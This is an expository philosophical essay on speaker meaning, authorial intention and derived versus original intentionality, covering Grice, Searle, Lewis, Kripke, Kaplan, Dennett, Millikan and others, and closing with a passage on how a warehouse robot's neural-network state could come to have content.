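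The Open University's *Searle's objection* suggests a weaker repair, in which Grice would require only that the speaker's intention fit what the speaker *thinks* the words mean. The soldier fails this test too, because he knows that the line doesn't mean "I am a German officer". The two repairs give different results for a soldier whose instructors have wrongly taught him that it does. People disagree about whether this soldier would mean that he was a German officer. It seems right to say that he would, just as the man who wrote "mint" meant milk, even though neither man's words had the meaning he intended.

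The original soldier also resembles the woman with the feathers. His plan depends on giving the Italians a false belief about German without their noticing, so a theory that requires openness can exclude him without mentioning convention. This is a good reason not to accept Searle's view completely. Another comes from an example by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, repeated in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which somebody who is asked how she feels takes a bottle of aspirin out of her handbag. She means that she isn't feeling well, although no rule gives a bottle of aspirin that meaning.

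### Searle's two levels

Searle later proposed an account of meaning that leaves the audience out. It builds on his idea of an intention in action, the trying that goes on while a person acts. The University of Western Ontario's notes work it out for a speaker who says "It is raining" and means it. The speaker's intention has two conditions of satisfaction:

- that this intention cause the speaker to produce the sounds "It is raining", and
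- that the sounds themselves have a condition of satisfaction, namely that it is raining.

A speaker intends to produce certain sounds, as a voter intends to raise an arm, and also makes those sounds into something that can be true or false. Searle calls this imposing conditions of satisfaction on conditions of satisfaction. Someone who repeats "It is raining" only to practise English pronunciation intends just the sounds. They might mispronounce the words, but they aren't making a false claim if it isn't raining.

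A speaker who means it can fail in more ways. If she has lost her voice and only croaks, she fails to produce the sounds she intended. If she speaks clearly but the sun is out, her statement fails because its truth condition isn't met. She has still done everything she intended *as a speaker*, since she produced the sounds and gave them that truth condition.

This allows for lying. A man who wants to put his family off a picnic says that it is raining, although he believes that it is dry. He produces the sounds and intends them to be true only if it is raining, as an honest speaker would. If he didn't, he would just be making noises, not lying. But he lacks the belief that his statement expresses. If it has in fact begun to rain, his statement is true, but he has still lied. A lying promise works the same way, except that the speaker lacks the intention to do what he promises.

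On Searle's view, communicating is a further step beyond meaning something, in which the speaker also wants a hearer to recognise what he has done. So Andy Capp can mean something in an empty bar, and Grice's analysis can be kept as an account of communicating. Bennett finds this neat and plausible, but he asks what it is to intend sounds to *represent* rain. If the answer is that the speaker means by them that it is raining, or is trying to make somebody think so, the account is circular. Searle himself allowed that the question might be impossible to answer without using words like "truth" or "meaning".

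His partial answer was that anyone who intends sounds to represent a state of affairs must intend it to be a criterion of the action's success that the state of affairs obtains. Bennett thinks that this is false, not merely incomplete. The liar at least shows that we would have to read it carefully. By his own standard, his action succeeds if the family stays at home, whatever the weather. Only the correctness of his *statement* depends on the weather. Since he doesn't care about the weather himself, we seem to need the rules of a language he shares with his family to explain why it is a standard for his statement.

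### Humpty Dumpty

If intentions fix meaning, speakers may seem able to mean whatever they like. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty says "There's glory for you!" to Alice and explains that by "glory" he meant "a nice knock-down argument". When she objects, he replies that a word means just what he chooses it to mean.

The standard answer is that people can't intend what they think they have no chance of bringing about. A man who knows he can't jump over a house can wish to do it, but he can hardly intend to. Similarly, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that someone who knows what "I know where the keys are" means can't ordinarily say it intending to convey that ostriches are flightless birds, because it would be irrational to expect anyone to understand. Humpty Dumpty admits that Alice couldn't have known what he meant until he told her, so if he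 was trying to communicate with her, he had no reason to expect to succeed.

A speaker can give a word a new meaning on an occasion, provided that the audience has some way of working it out. The philosopher Keith Donnellan made this point in 1968, when a critic accused him of siding with Humpty Dumpty. He said that if he ended his reply with "There's glory for you", he would mean "There's a nice knock-down argument for you", and his readers would understand him because they had just been reading about Humpty Dumpty.

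However, this constraint depends on what the speaker expects, and expectations can be unreasonable. If Humpty Dumpty sincerely believed that everybody used "glory" his way, he could intend Alice to understand him, and on Grice's theory he would mean what he says he meant. That result is tolerable for speaker meaning, but "glory" would still have its ordinary meaning in English, and the theory still has to explain where that meaning comes from.

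### Conventions

Grice held that "Snow is white" means that snow is white because that is what people normally mean by it. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) explained how such a pattern could persist across a whole community without anyone having agreed to it. In a country where people drive on the right, nearly everyone does so, expects the others to, and prefers to as long as the others do. Driving on the left would have worked equally well if everyone had done it. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Lewis calls a regularity with these features a convention.

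Lewis thought of a language as a pairing of sentences with the conditions under which they are true. In a later paper, he held that a community uses a particular language if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in it. Its members try not to utter sentences that are false in that language, and they tend to believe what others say in it. English speakers could have used "mint" for milk, but each of them has reason to use it for mint because the others do. One speaker's slip of the pen doesn't change what the word means in English, and neither does one speaker's decision, like Humpty Dumpty's, to give it a new meaning.

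This gives intentions a smaller part in fixing what a sentence means on a given occasion, but doesn't remove them. A convention exists only because many people have certain beliefs and preferences, and Lewis argued that people who follow a signalling convention normally have the intentions Grice described. Bennett, who combined the two theories, says we can understand meaning without convention, just as we can understand driving on the right without it. But conventions make it much easier to get a meaning across. The woman can expect her husband to understand her remark about the yard because they have both relied on such sentences for years.

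Lewis's account has trouble with sentences that nobody uses. English contains infinitely many sentences, and most are too long for anyone to say. Another language could agree with English on every sentence of ordinary length but give all the very long ones different meanings. People who are truthful and trusting in English would be equally truthful and trusting in that language, so the convention alone doesn't settle which one they speak. Lewis eventually replied that we should extend the pattern of actual use in the simplest way, as a straightforward grammar would. This is sensible, but it means that the language people speak depends on simplicity as well as convention.

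### Smith, Jones and the leaves

A speaker can use a name to refer to someone other than its bearer, even when the speaker knows the language and makes no verbal slip. In a 1977 paper, Saul Kripke imagines two people who see Smith in the distance and take him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" The other answers, "Raking the leaves." In their common language, "Jones" names Jones, not Smith, but the two people are looking at Smith and in some sense are talking about him.

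Kripke distinguishes *semantic reference*, what the words refer to in the language, from *speaker's reference*, what the speaker is referring to on the occasion. Suppose a speaker mistakes another man for Jones and calls him "Jones". Kripke traces the semantic reference to her general intention to use "Jones" for Jones, and the speaker's reference to her specific intention to talk about the man she sees. Normally the two intentions pick out the same person, and she wrongly believes that they do here.

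If Jones is indoors asleep, "Jones is raking the leaves" is false, although the speaker has said something true *about Smith*. Kripke used the distinction against Donnellan, who had argued that descriptions such as "the man drinking champagne" can refer to a man who is really drinking water. Kripke replied that this might be only speaker's reference. Suppose we simply stipulated that in some language a description could never refer to anyone who didn't fit it. Speakers of that language would still make mistakes about who was drinking what, and they would still manage to talk about the wrong man. The fact that English speakers do so therefore can't show that English descriptions work differently. (How "Jones" came to name Jones is another matter, which Kripke explained by a chain of earlier uses.)

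### Pointing at the wrong picture

The word "that" makes it harder to explain semantic reference without appealing to the speaker's intention. In English, "mint" refers to a plant and "Jones" to a man, but "that" has no fixed referent. Something about the occasion has to supply one, and the obvious candidate is what the speaker has in mind.

In a 1978 paper, David Kaplan described a case that counts against this view. A picture of Rudolf Carnap has long hung on the wall behind Kaplan's desk. Without turning round, he points to the spot and says, "That is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century." But somebody has replaced it with a picture of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice-president. Kaplan concluded that he has said something false about the picture of Agnew, even though he had the picture of Carnap in mind.

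By 1989 Kaplan had changed his view. He now held that in ordinary cases, where the speaker is looking at something, the speaker's *directing intention* fixes the referent and the pointing only makes that intention visible. We can still say that he referred to the picture of Agnew, because he has more than one intention. He intends to talk about the picture he is pointing at and about his picture of Carnap, and he believes they are the same picture. Kent Bach argued that the intention that counts is the one the speaker wants the audience to rely on in working out what he is referring to. Kaplan wants his audience to look where he is pointing, so the intention that counts is the one about the picture there, which is of Agnew.

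On Jeffrey King's *coordination account*, a use of "that" refers to an object if the speaker intends it to and a competent, attentive and reasonable hearer, who knows what the people in the conversation take for granted, would recognise that intention. The hearer is idealised so that a speaker doesn't fail to refer merely because the actual listener isn't paying attention. Suppose a woman looks at a field with twenty dogs in it and says "That one bites", with a particular dog in mind but without pointing or giving any other clue. On King's account, her "that one" doesn't refer to that dog, because even the idealised hearer couldn't tell which one she meant.

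King's account seems right about the dogs. Kaplan's case is more awkward for it, because an old friend who remembers what used to hang there could recognise both of Kaplan's intentions. King saw that speakers can have conflicting intentions and that his account needs a way to decide which one counts. Still, requiring the intention to be recognisable solves Humpty Dumpty's problem more firmly than Donnellan's answer does, because a deluded speaker may expect people to understand him even when a reasonable hearer couldn't.

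Others think the rules of language can do even this. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, defend an account based on social convention and the mechanics of producing language. They grant that people have communicative intentions that usually succeed, but say that what people produce can differ from what they have in mind. They apply the same account to language models.

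### Authors and their works

The man with the shopping list could have told his wife that he meant milk. Readers usually can't ask a novelist what he or she meant, and critics disagree about whether the answer would settle what the novel means.

In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), the critic William Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley argued that a poet's intentions don't settle what a poem means. They reasoned that if a poet did what he intended, the poem itself shows what that was, and if he failed, his letters and diaries are evidence only of an intention that never made it into the poem. Their example was a line about mermaids in T. S. Eliot's "The Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock", which may allude to a line by John Donne. They said that if a critic wrote to Eliot to ask, his answer would have nothing to do with the poem. They did allow historical evidence about what words meant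 when the poem was written.

Irony is a problem for this argument. In 1702 Daniel Defoe, a Protestant dissenter, published a pamphlet that recommended banishing dissenters and hanging their preachers. He meant to ridicule people who talked like that, but some of them took it at face value and agreed. A bigot could have written the same words in earnest. So an author can succeed in writing irony even when the words alone don't show it, and to recognize the irony we need to know something about who wrote them and why.

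*Actual intentionalists* hold that a work means what its author meant by it. E. D. Hirsch defended a strong version in 1967, distinguishing a text's meaning, which stays the same, from its significance for later readers, which changes. Noël Carroll has compared reading to conversation, where we want to understand the speaker and would feel cheated if we settled for an interesting misunderstanding. He gives the example of Ed Wood's badly made film *Plan 9 from Outer Space*. Wood was trying to make an ordinary cheap thriller, so the film's discontinuities are mistakes, even though a clever critic could present them as a deliberate attack on Hollywood conventions.

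An author's intentions even help settle which words belong to a text. The critic F. O. Matthiessen admired the phrase "soiled fish of the sea" in Herman Melville's *White-Jacket*, and thought hardly anyone but Melville could have written it. Melville had written "coiled", and a printer introduced the error. Editors correct such errors because they want the words the author chose. Wimsatt and Beardsley could accept this and still deny that Melville's intentions determine what the correct words mean.

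The main difficulty for actual intentionalism is that authors can fail to express what they intend. If a poet writes "mint" and means milk, the poem doesn't mention milk. Most defenders now hold a moderate version, on which the author's intention selects among the meanings the text can bear but can't add to them. This version is much like Donnellan's answer to Humpty Dumpty. Its defenders also give up the claim that intention is sufficient for meaning, because where an intention fails, any meaning the text has must come from the conventions of the language.

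*Hypothetical intentionalists* say that a work means what a suitably informed audience would most reasonably take its author to have intended. Jerrold Levinson, who defends this view, lets readers use the author's earlier works and public facts about the author's life and times, but not private statements of what the work means. But he thinks the author's actual intentions do count in determining what *kind* of thing the author was making, such as a poem or a novel. The view explains how Defoe's pamphlet can be ironic without making its meaning depend on a private note. It also allows that a work can fail to mean what its author intended, since a reasonable reader won't attribute an intention that the text gives no sign of. In both respects it resembles King's account of "that".

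Critics find it strange to keep preferring the best hypothesis about what an author meant after learning that it is false. Suppose that readers have good reason to take a novel as a satire, but then find a letter in which the author says she meant every word. A detective with an excellent case against the butler would drop it if the gardener confessed. Levinson answers that the readers were looking for the meaning of a work the author had offered to the public, which can differ from what she meant by it. If he is right, the novel can be a satire although she didn't mean it as one, just as the word on the shopping list meant mint although the man meant milk.

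## How artefacts get content from the people who make and use them

A novel and a car's fuel gauge both have derived intentionality, which means they owe their aboutness to people. A novelist chooses the novel's words, whatever they turn out to mean, but nobody chooses where the gauge's needle points. Even so, when the needle points to "half", that reading is about the petrol in one particular tank. Dennett and Haugeland describe a view on which sentences, pictures and diagrams are extensions of their users' minds. This is easy to picture for a sentence, since somebody thinks something and writes it down, but it's harder to see how anybody's mind extends into a needle.

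### Lists, maps and gauges

The shopping list is the simplest case. The man thinks of milk and makes a mark that has the same content as his thought. Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, gives a definition that fits it well. A thing has a semantic property, such as being about milk, derivatively if

1. it has the property,
2. something else has the same property, and
3. the other thing's having it is at least part of the cause of the first thing's having it.

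The man can convey his content with an English word, but the public language then limits what he can do, as it did when he wrote "mint". He can also invent a sign. If he draws a cross to stand for milk, the cross is about milk because he decided it would be. If his wife brings home hot cross buns, she has misread it.

Map-makers give content to many marks at once by deciding that blue lines stand for rivers and a centimetre for a kilometre, and printing both decisions in the key. After that, every blue line represents a river with a certain course. Map-makers have sometimes added a street that doesn't exist to catch rivals who copy their work. They don't believe the street exists, but the map still represents it, and a visitor who goes looking for it can fairly complain that the map is wrong. As with a liar's statement, the content comes from the conventions the makers adopted, whatever they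 believe about the town.

The makers of a fuel gauge determine even less of its content. In a common design, a float rises and falls with the petrol and changes an electric current, which moves the needle. The makers choose this mechanism and mark the dial so that each position stands for a level. When the gauge in a particular car reads half full, they aren't thinking about that tank, and perhaps nobody has ever had the thought that it is half full. Horst's definition therefore doesn't fit the gauge, because it requires something else to have had the same content. The makers supply a rule that pairs positions with levels, and the petrol determines which content the gauge has at any moment.

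Although the petrol moves the needle, we still need the makers to explain how the gauge can be wrong, as we did with the drinks machine. The philosopher Fred Dretske, whose view Dennett (1988) discusses at length in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, separates what a signal indicates from what it is supposed to indicate. If a short circuit makes a doorbell ring, the ring doesn't indicate that somebody is pressing the button, even though the designers built it to do that. Similarly, if the float sticks, the needle indicates only a stuck float, though people built it to indicate how much petrol there is.

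Makers and users may disagree about what an instrument shows. A user can change what it represents by setting a new standard for it, but not by privately allowing for its errors. Suppose a driver learns that her fuel gauge points to a quarter when the tank is empty. She can now tell from that reading that the tank is empty, but the gauge is still wrong. If she tapes over the dial and draws new marks on it, she has recalibrated the gauge, and the same needle position now represents an empty tank.

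Dennett doubts that anyone's intentions settle what an artefact is for. Someone trying to make a pocket watch might produce something useless as a watch but superb as a paperweight. Dennett says the maker's aim is a fact about the past, and a later user who adopts the object for some purpose may be a fool. He thinks it's better to work out what a thing is for from what it does well. This is sensible for the paperweight but less helpful for identifying errors. A gauge that always reads a quarter too high is very good at showing the level plus a quarter, but people want it to show the actual level.

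### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle divides talk of aboutness into three kinds. He compares a person who is thirsty, a French sentence that means "I am very thirsty", and a lawn that somebody calls thirsty because it needs water. The person's thirst has *intrinsic* intentionality, Searle's term for what other philosophers usually call original intentionality. The sentence has derived intentionality. The lawn has only *as if* intentionality, which means it has none, though it is convenient to talk as if it did. Biologists talk this way too. Dennett cites a biochemistry textbook's statement that an enzyme "corrects its own errors".

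A single device can involve both derived and as-if intentionality. The position of a fuel gauge's needle really is about petrol, though its content is derived. But a driver who says that the gauge *thinks* the tank is half full is speaking as if it had thoughts. Searle, whom Stone and Stojnić quote, says we naturally credit our tools with intentionality metaphorically because they are extensions of our purposes. So when a machine produces a true sentence, we can accept that the sentence has derived content without accepting that the machine believes it.

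### Making sense of a formal system

In 1981 John Haugeland gave an account of how a computer's outputs can have derived content. He describes a computer as an automatic formal system, a machine that moves symbols around by rules that depend only on their shapes and positions. Horst points out that people often misunderstand the word "formal", which describes how the machine handles the symbols and doesn't imply that they are meaningless. On Haugeland's account, we interpret such a system by finding meanings for its outputs that consistently make reasonable sense, given its earlier inputs and its other outputs.

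Suppose somebody finds a machine with keys marked P, Q, R, S and a star. Pressing P, star, P makes it print Q. P, star, Q gives R, and Q, star, Q gives S. If the letters stand for 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the star for "plus", all three results are true, since 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 4. If the star stood for "minus", all three would be false. An engineer who gets the rules for the shapes right will get true sums without checking each one. This is the point of Haugeland's slogan that "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself".

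Requiring the outputs to make reasonable sense rules out most interpretations of the machine's symbols but leaves at least two. Suppose the letters stood instead for 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the star for "times". Then the outputs would be 2 × 2 = 4, 2 × 4 = 8 and 4 × 4 = 16, which are also true. Adding more keys wouldn't rule out this interpretation, because multiplying powers of two always amounts to adding their exponents. Nothing inside the machine favours either interpretation, so if it is an adding machine, that is because people built it or use it to add.

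### Sentences that nobody wrote

Designers can also fix the content of sentences they never see. A bank's staff write one template, which states that the customer's account is overdrawn by a certain amount, and a program fills in the names and figures. A customer may read "You are overdrawn by £40" even though nobody at the bank has ever had that thought about them. As with the gauge, people supplied a rule, and the records determine the content of each message under that rule.

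Stone and Stojnić mention several systems of this sort, such as railway signs that summarise how the trains are running, and programs that turn a weather simulation into a written forecast or a match's scoring record into a news report. Engineers build the more advanced ones as a series of explicit decisions, so that the text is grammatical and faithful to the data. They might, for example, make the program write "heavy rain" whenever the predicted rainfall passes a certain figure, so they know in advance what will lie behind each use of the phrase. This also lets us distinguish errors in the data from errors in the program. A forecast may be false because the simulation was wrong, or because a programmer swapped the columns for morning and evening in correct data. Even after the swap, "morning" doesn't mean evening, because the engineers have committed themselves to using English.

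The word "you" seems hard to explain this way, because the designers have never heard of most of the bank's customers. Stone and Stojnić reply that the same puzzle arises without computers. They use the philosopher Andy Egan's example of a billboard that tells passing motorists "Jesus loves you". The people who put it up don't have any particular driver in mind, but they can intend to address whoever reads it, so the sentence makes a different claim for each driver. The bank's intention is also general, but the bank intends to address the customer each letter is meant for, not whoever reads it. If a neighbour opens the letter by mistake, "you" therefore still refers to the customer, whereas if he drives past the billboard, "you" refers to him.

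Philip Nickel, in 2013, and Green and Michel, in 2022, argued that such systems can speak as proxies for the people who design, develop and deploy them. We already accept that one person can speak for another. A lawyer can commit a client to terms that the client hasn't read, and a bank can hardly disown a computer-written loan offer on the grounds that no employee composed it. The idea also suits large organisations, where many people each contribute a little to a text and none of them intends the whole. But it mainly explains who is responsible for the words. A bank would also be responsible for a letter of gibberish, and that wouldn't give the gibberish a meaning. The bank's ordinary letters get their meaning from the template, the records and the rules of English. This explanation depends on somebody having written rules that connect the data to the words, which nobody has done for a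 language model.

### The coin machine and the survival robot

All these examples trace the content of artefacts back to people's thoughts, apparently on the assumption that thoughts don't get their content from anything else. Dennett rejects this assumption, which he mocks as the doctrine that we are "Unmeant Meaners". He uses the example of the drinks machine that went to Panama. When he first brought up such machines, the philosopher Jerry Fodor told him they were irrelevant, since artefacts obviously have only derived intentionality. Dennett thinks the machines show that people's intentionality is derived too.

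Dennett asks what the machine's accepting state means the first time a Panamanian puts a quarter-balboa into it. By then the machine may have spent ten years accepting American quarters. Has it correctly detected a balboa, or has it mistaken one for an American quarter? Dennett, following Ruth Millikan, thinks the answer depends on how the machine got to Panama. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect balboas, its first acceptance is correct. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean something once somebody sees what the machine is good for. The machine's insides are the same in both cases. Dennett says that where its history leaves the question open, no further fact would settle it.

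Many philosophers would accept all this about a drinks machine but not about a person. Dennett imagines a man called Jones who is taken to a planet that has schmorses instead of horses. Only trained biologists with special apparatus can tell the two apart, and the locals also call their animals "horses". Jones looks at a schmorse. Does he falsely believe that he is seeing a horse, or truly believe that he is seeing a schmorse? Believers in original intentionality tend to think there must be an answer, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks Jones is in the same position as the machine.

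To persuade them, he tells a story about a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. Something has to protect the capsule and supply it with energy for over four hundred years, and the sleeper can't count on distant descendants to do it. A fixed installation couldn't move if somebody decided to build a road there, so the sleeper builds a giant robot to carry the capsule around. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers, compete or ally with other people's robots, and set itself new goals, without anyone awake to guide it. It may begin projects that last a century, and another robot may even talk it into giving up its mission.

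If artefacts can have only derived intentionality, this robot's intentionality is derived too, however well it plans. But biologists such as Richard Dawkins describe organisms, including people, as survival machines for their genes. Our relation to our genes would then be like the robot's relation to the sleeper, and our intentionality would be derived from theirs.

Dennett sees the obvious objection, which is that genes are stupid and have only as if intentionality. How could the literal depend on the metaphorical? His answer is that the designer is natural selection, and the genes only benefit from its designs. Selection favoured hearts because they pump blood and not because they make a rhythmic sound, so hearts exist for a reason, although nobody ever had that reason in mind. He says that nature appreciated such reasons "without representing them". If anything has original intentionality,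 he thinks it is natural selection. A shopping list in the head, on this view, gets its meaning from a larger scheme of purposes, just as a list on paper does. He concludes that we have no special authority over what our own thoughts mean, and that sometimes there is no fact about what they mean. (Not everyone who thinks that natural selection fixes the content of thoughts, a view called teleosemantics, agrees that this makes the content borrowed.)

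### Does an explanation make a content borrowed?

Horst finds two arguments in Dennett. The stronger one is that genes really do have content and pass it on to us, which Horst thinks most readers will find quite suspect. In the weaker one, Dennett only asks why, if content can pass from one thing to another, the chain should stop at our thoughts. That is a fair question, but it doesn't show that the chain goes any further.

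Dennett's own description of natural selection also counts against him. If selection represents nothing, it has no content to pass on, so on Horst's definition our thoughts don't derive their content from it. The gauge's makers, unlike natural selection, had a content in mind, namely that the needle should show the level of the petrol. That difference remains even if, as Dennett might reply, the makers didn't pass on a content either.

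The distinction needed here comes from a dispute between Adams and Aizawa and the philosopher Andy Clark over whether something like a notebook can be part of a mind. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa hold that cognition has to involve some content that isn't derived. Clark objected that people can picture overlapping circles that stand for overlapping sets, and that circles have this meaning only by convention. Adams and Aizawa reply that a convention explains what circles mean on paper but leaves open how a mental image of them gets its content. Perhaps nobody could have had the image without the convention, but that is a fact about history. Nobody could have had a mental image of a car before there were cars either, yet the image can't have copied its content from the car, because a car isn't about anything.

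Adams and Aizawa add that people can set up a convention only for things they can pick out. A community can agree that a yellow flag will mean surrender, but not that a certain pattern of firing in somebody's brain will, since nobody knows which pattern to choose. At present, scientists identify such states only by first working out what the person is thinking. Adams and Aizawa don't mention natural selection here, but their point also applies to it. Evolution may well explain why we have thoughts with content without being a source we copied that content from.

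Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, makes a similar point directly against Dennett. His shirt is white partly because he avoided dripping coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived. When we call a computer's intentionality derived, he says, we mean something stronger, that the programmer's design is *enough* to explain what the computer is supposed to do. Likewise, a corkscrew is for opening bottles because somebody designed it, or others of its type, to open them.

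Nanay then argues that natural selection can't fix functions that simply. Selection favoured our ancestors' hearts, so it explains what a living person's heart is for only if that heart belongs to the same type as theirs. We can't define the type by the function of pumping blood, because that function is what we wanted to explain. Shape can't define it either, because fish hearts differ from ours and some hearts are malformed. Shared descent isn't enough, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg share an ancestry but are different kinds of limb. The argument is ingenious, but it would count against *any* account on which selection gives organs their functions, and many people will be surer that hearts are for pumping than they are of its premises. The shirt example is a simpler and stronger objection.

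Others attack the distinction between derived and underived content by asking why it should matter where content came from. David Cole's *Against Derived Intentionality* starts by observing that beliefs, sentences, stories, paintings and signs all represent something, which suggests that "derived" describes a thing's history. Menary, in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, notes that Adams and Aizawa themselves find no difference between derived and underived *content*, only between the ways in which things get it, and concludes that the distinction is unimportant for cognition.

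This objection works only if lists and thoughts are "about" milk in the same sense, and Horst suggests that they may not be. He borrows an example from Aristotle. We call both people and food healthy, but we call food healthy because it helps to keep people healthy. Perhaps, in the same way, when we call the position of a petrol gauge's needle "about" petrol, we mean only that people built the gauge to show them how much petrol there is. This seems a natural way to think of the gauge. It would mean that nothing passes from the makers' minds into the needle, and that "borrowed" was a misleading word. But it wouldn't tell us which other artefacts are like the gauge.

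### What being designed leaves open

The fact that people designed a system doesn't settle whether all its content comes from them. Horst points out that Searle's arguments show at most that familiar symbols, such as writing, speech and the symbols in computers, get their content from people, not that all symbols must. According to Aizawa's *Reply to Fisher* (2010), Fisher was shocked that Adams and Aizawa had never argued that objects outside the head can't have underived content. In their debate with Clark, Adams and Aizawa treat where cognition occurs as an empirical question. Nanay says that his case against Dennett doesn't show that computers can't think.

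Dretske went further when Dennett told him about the robot. He thought that people could make an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality, though not one that had it from the moment of its creation. The functions engineers planned for the robot's states would only be assigned, but those states could acquire functions of their own as the robot learned from its surroundings. Fodor objected that any line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be mistaken is arbitrary, because nothing marks the end of learning. Dennett added that if learning can give states content within one lifetime, natural selection should be able to do so over many. Both objections challenge Dretske's claim that learning is special, but neither shows that everything in a designed system gets its content from the designers.

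One way to test whether a state's content depends on people is to change the people and keep the system the same. The content of the drinks machine's state changed when the machine got new owners. Now suppose the sleeper in the robot dies in 2200 and nobody else knows what the robot was for. The robot still looks for fuel, and it still runs short if it mistakes a tank of water for a tank of oil. If the state that caused this mistake has any content, that content no longer depends on what anybody wants the robot to do.

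Searle could still answer that the state has no content, and that the robot looks for fuel only in the sense in which a lawn is thirsty. Showing that the state doesn't borrow its content from living people doesn't show that it has any. States of the same system can also differ in where their content comes from. The robot might have a dial that shows engineers the capsule's temperature. The dial would get its content from people, as a fuel gauge does, even if the states that steer the robot did not.

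## Where an intention's own content comes from

The mark on the shopping list is about milk because the man had milk in mind, but we still need to explain what makes his intention about milk. He can't have just decided that it would be, since that decision would also have content that needs explaining. Most recent theories try to explain the content of mental states by things that have no content themselves, such as causes, patterns of behaviour or a history of selection.

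The content of intentions is harder to explain by their causes than the content of perceptions. When a woman sees a chair, the chair helps to cause her experience, and it's natural to think that this makes the experience about the chair. When she intends to build a chair, there is no chair yet to cause her intention, and if she gives up there never will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* presents Roderick Chisholm's argument that aboutness can't be a physical relation, because a physical relation requires both related things to exist. Water can stream down a hill only if there is water and a hill, but Billy can hope to meet a unicorn although there are no unicorns.

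One answer is that people put such thoughts together from simpler ones, about horses and horns, or about oak and legs. That may be right, but it leaves open where the simpler thoughts get their content. It also doesn't explain what makes a thought about a chair an intention rather than a belief, since the woman could equally believe that there will be a chair by Saturday. Speaks separates what makes a state a belief, for example, from what gives it its content. Philosophers have mostly asked the second question about beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is much less work on states like desires.

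The theories can be compared using the example of a robot that fetches goods in a warehouse. Its controller is a neural network, and one of the network's internal states, G, drives the robot to shelf 7. If a pallet blocks the aisle, the robot goes round it. G developed while the network was learning to fetch things, and the engineers noticed it only afterwards, so they can't have given it a content in the way the makers of a fuel gauge give one to the gauge. If G is a directive representation, a state whose job is to bring about what it represents, what makes it about reaching shelf 7? And if the robot ends up at shelf 8, what makes that a failure?

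### Causes and information

Smoke carries information about fire, and many philosophers have tried to explain content in terms of this kind of connection. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* gives Fred Dretske's strict definition, on which a state carries the information that something is so if the probability that it is so is 1, given the state and certain background conditions. Weaker definitions require only that the state make it more probable.

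G usually follows an order for something on shelf 7, so it carries information about orders. But driving to a shelf isn't reporting an order, so for a directive state like G, we should presumably look at what it causes instead. G makes it likely that the robot will soon be at shelf 7, and it can do that before the robot gets there.

This leaves no room for failure. Philosophers call the difficulty the *disjunction problem*, and Millière and Buckner illustrate it with a frog that has a neural state caused by flies and occasionally by bees. If the state is about whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong. Similarly, if the robot's wheels sometimes slip and G takes it to shelf 8, then G is about reaching shelf 7 or shelf 8, and the robot never fails. We can't pick the most common result either, because a goalkeeper intends to save every penalty but lets most of them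 in.

Causal theorists have tried to pick out the right causes without mentioning content. Robert Stalnaker appealed to what would cause a state under ideal conditions. For G, we might ask where it would take the robot if nothing interfered. But a wet floor interferes only if the robot is supposed to reach shelf 7. If it were supposed to slide into shelf 8, the wet floor would help. Jerry Fodor proposed that mistakes depend on correct cases and not the other way round. Bees set off the frog's state only because flies do, whereas flies would still set it off if bees didn't. This separates flies from bees, but it may pick out the wrong link in the causal chain. G takes the robot to shelf 7 only because it turns the wheels, so the proposal could imply that G is about turning the wheels, which nobody wants to conclude.

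Dretske worried about a similar problem in certain ocean bacteria, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. These bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them down towards magnetic north, and so into low-oxygen mud, where they thrive. If somebody holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. That looks like a mistake if the magnets are supposed to indicate low-oxygen mud, but not if they are supposed to indicate magnetic north. Suppose the robot finds shelf 7 by a radio beacon, and somebody moves the beacon to the loading bay. If G is about the beacon, the robot succeeds when it drives to the bay.

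Dretske answered that a creature's states can be about distant things if the creature can learn any number of new ways of detecting them. A robot that could also learn to use a camera, a map or the number on the shelf would have no fixed set of signals for G to be about. Philosophers disagree about whether his answer solves the problem, but it suggests a sensible test, which is to see whether the robot ignores the beacon when its camera shows the wrong shelf.

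### What the state is for

Teleosemantics tries to explain content by functions that come from a history of selection. A diseased pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. In *Pushmi-pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) argues that misrepresentation is possible because a thing can fail to perform its function. If training preserved G because it got the robot to shelf 7, then getting it there is G's function. The robot fails when it ends up at shelf 8, however often that happens.

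On Millikan's theory, a representation stands between a producer and a consumer that evolution or learning has fitted to work together. A beaver that senses danger splashes its tail on the water, and other beavers dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so the splash represents danger. With a directive representation, the consumer's function is to *make* the world match the representation. The part of the controller that reads orders produces G, and the steering is supposed to bring about what G represents.

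Many simple signals seem to both describe the world and direct behavior. A honeybee's dance tells other bees where the nectar is and also sends them there. Millikan calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after Hugh Lofting's two-headed animal. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that, if we add the claim that these signals do both to the rest of teleosemantics, every representation turns out to do both. That would be awkward, because we need direction of fit to distinguish intentions from beliefs. Millikan held that a purely directive state is useless unless it can combine with representations of facts, so we can tell such states from pushmi-pullyu ones by checking whether they combine in this way. If the robot stores a map separately, and changing the map makes the same state G produce a different route, then G works more like an intention than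 like a bee's dance.

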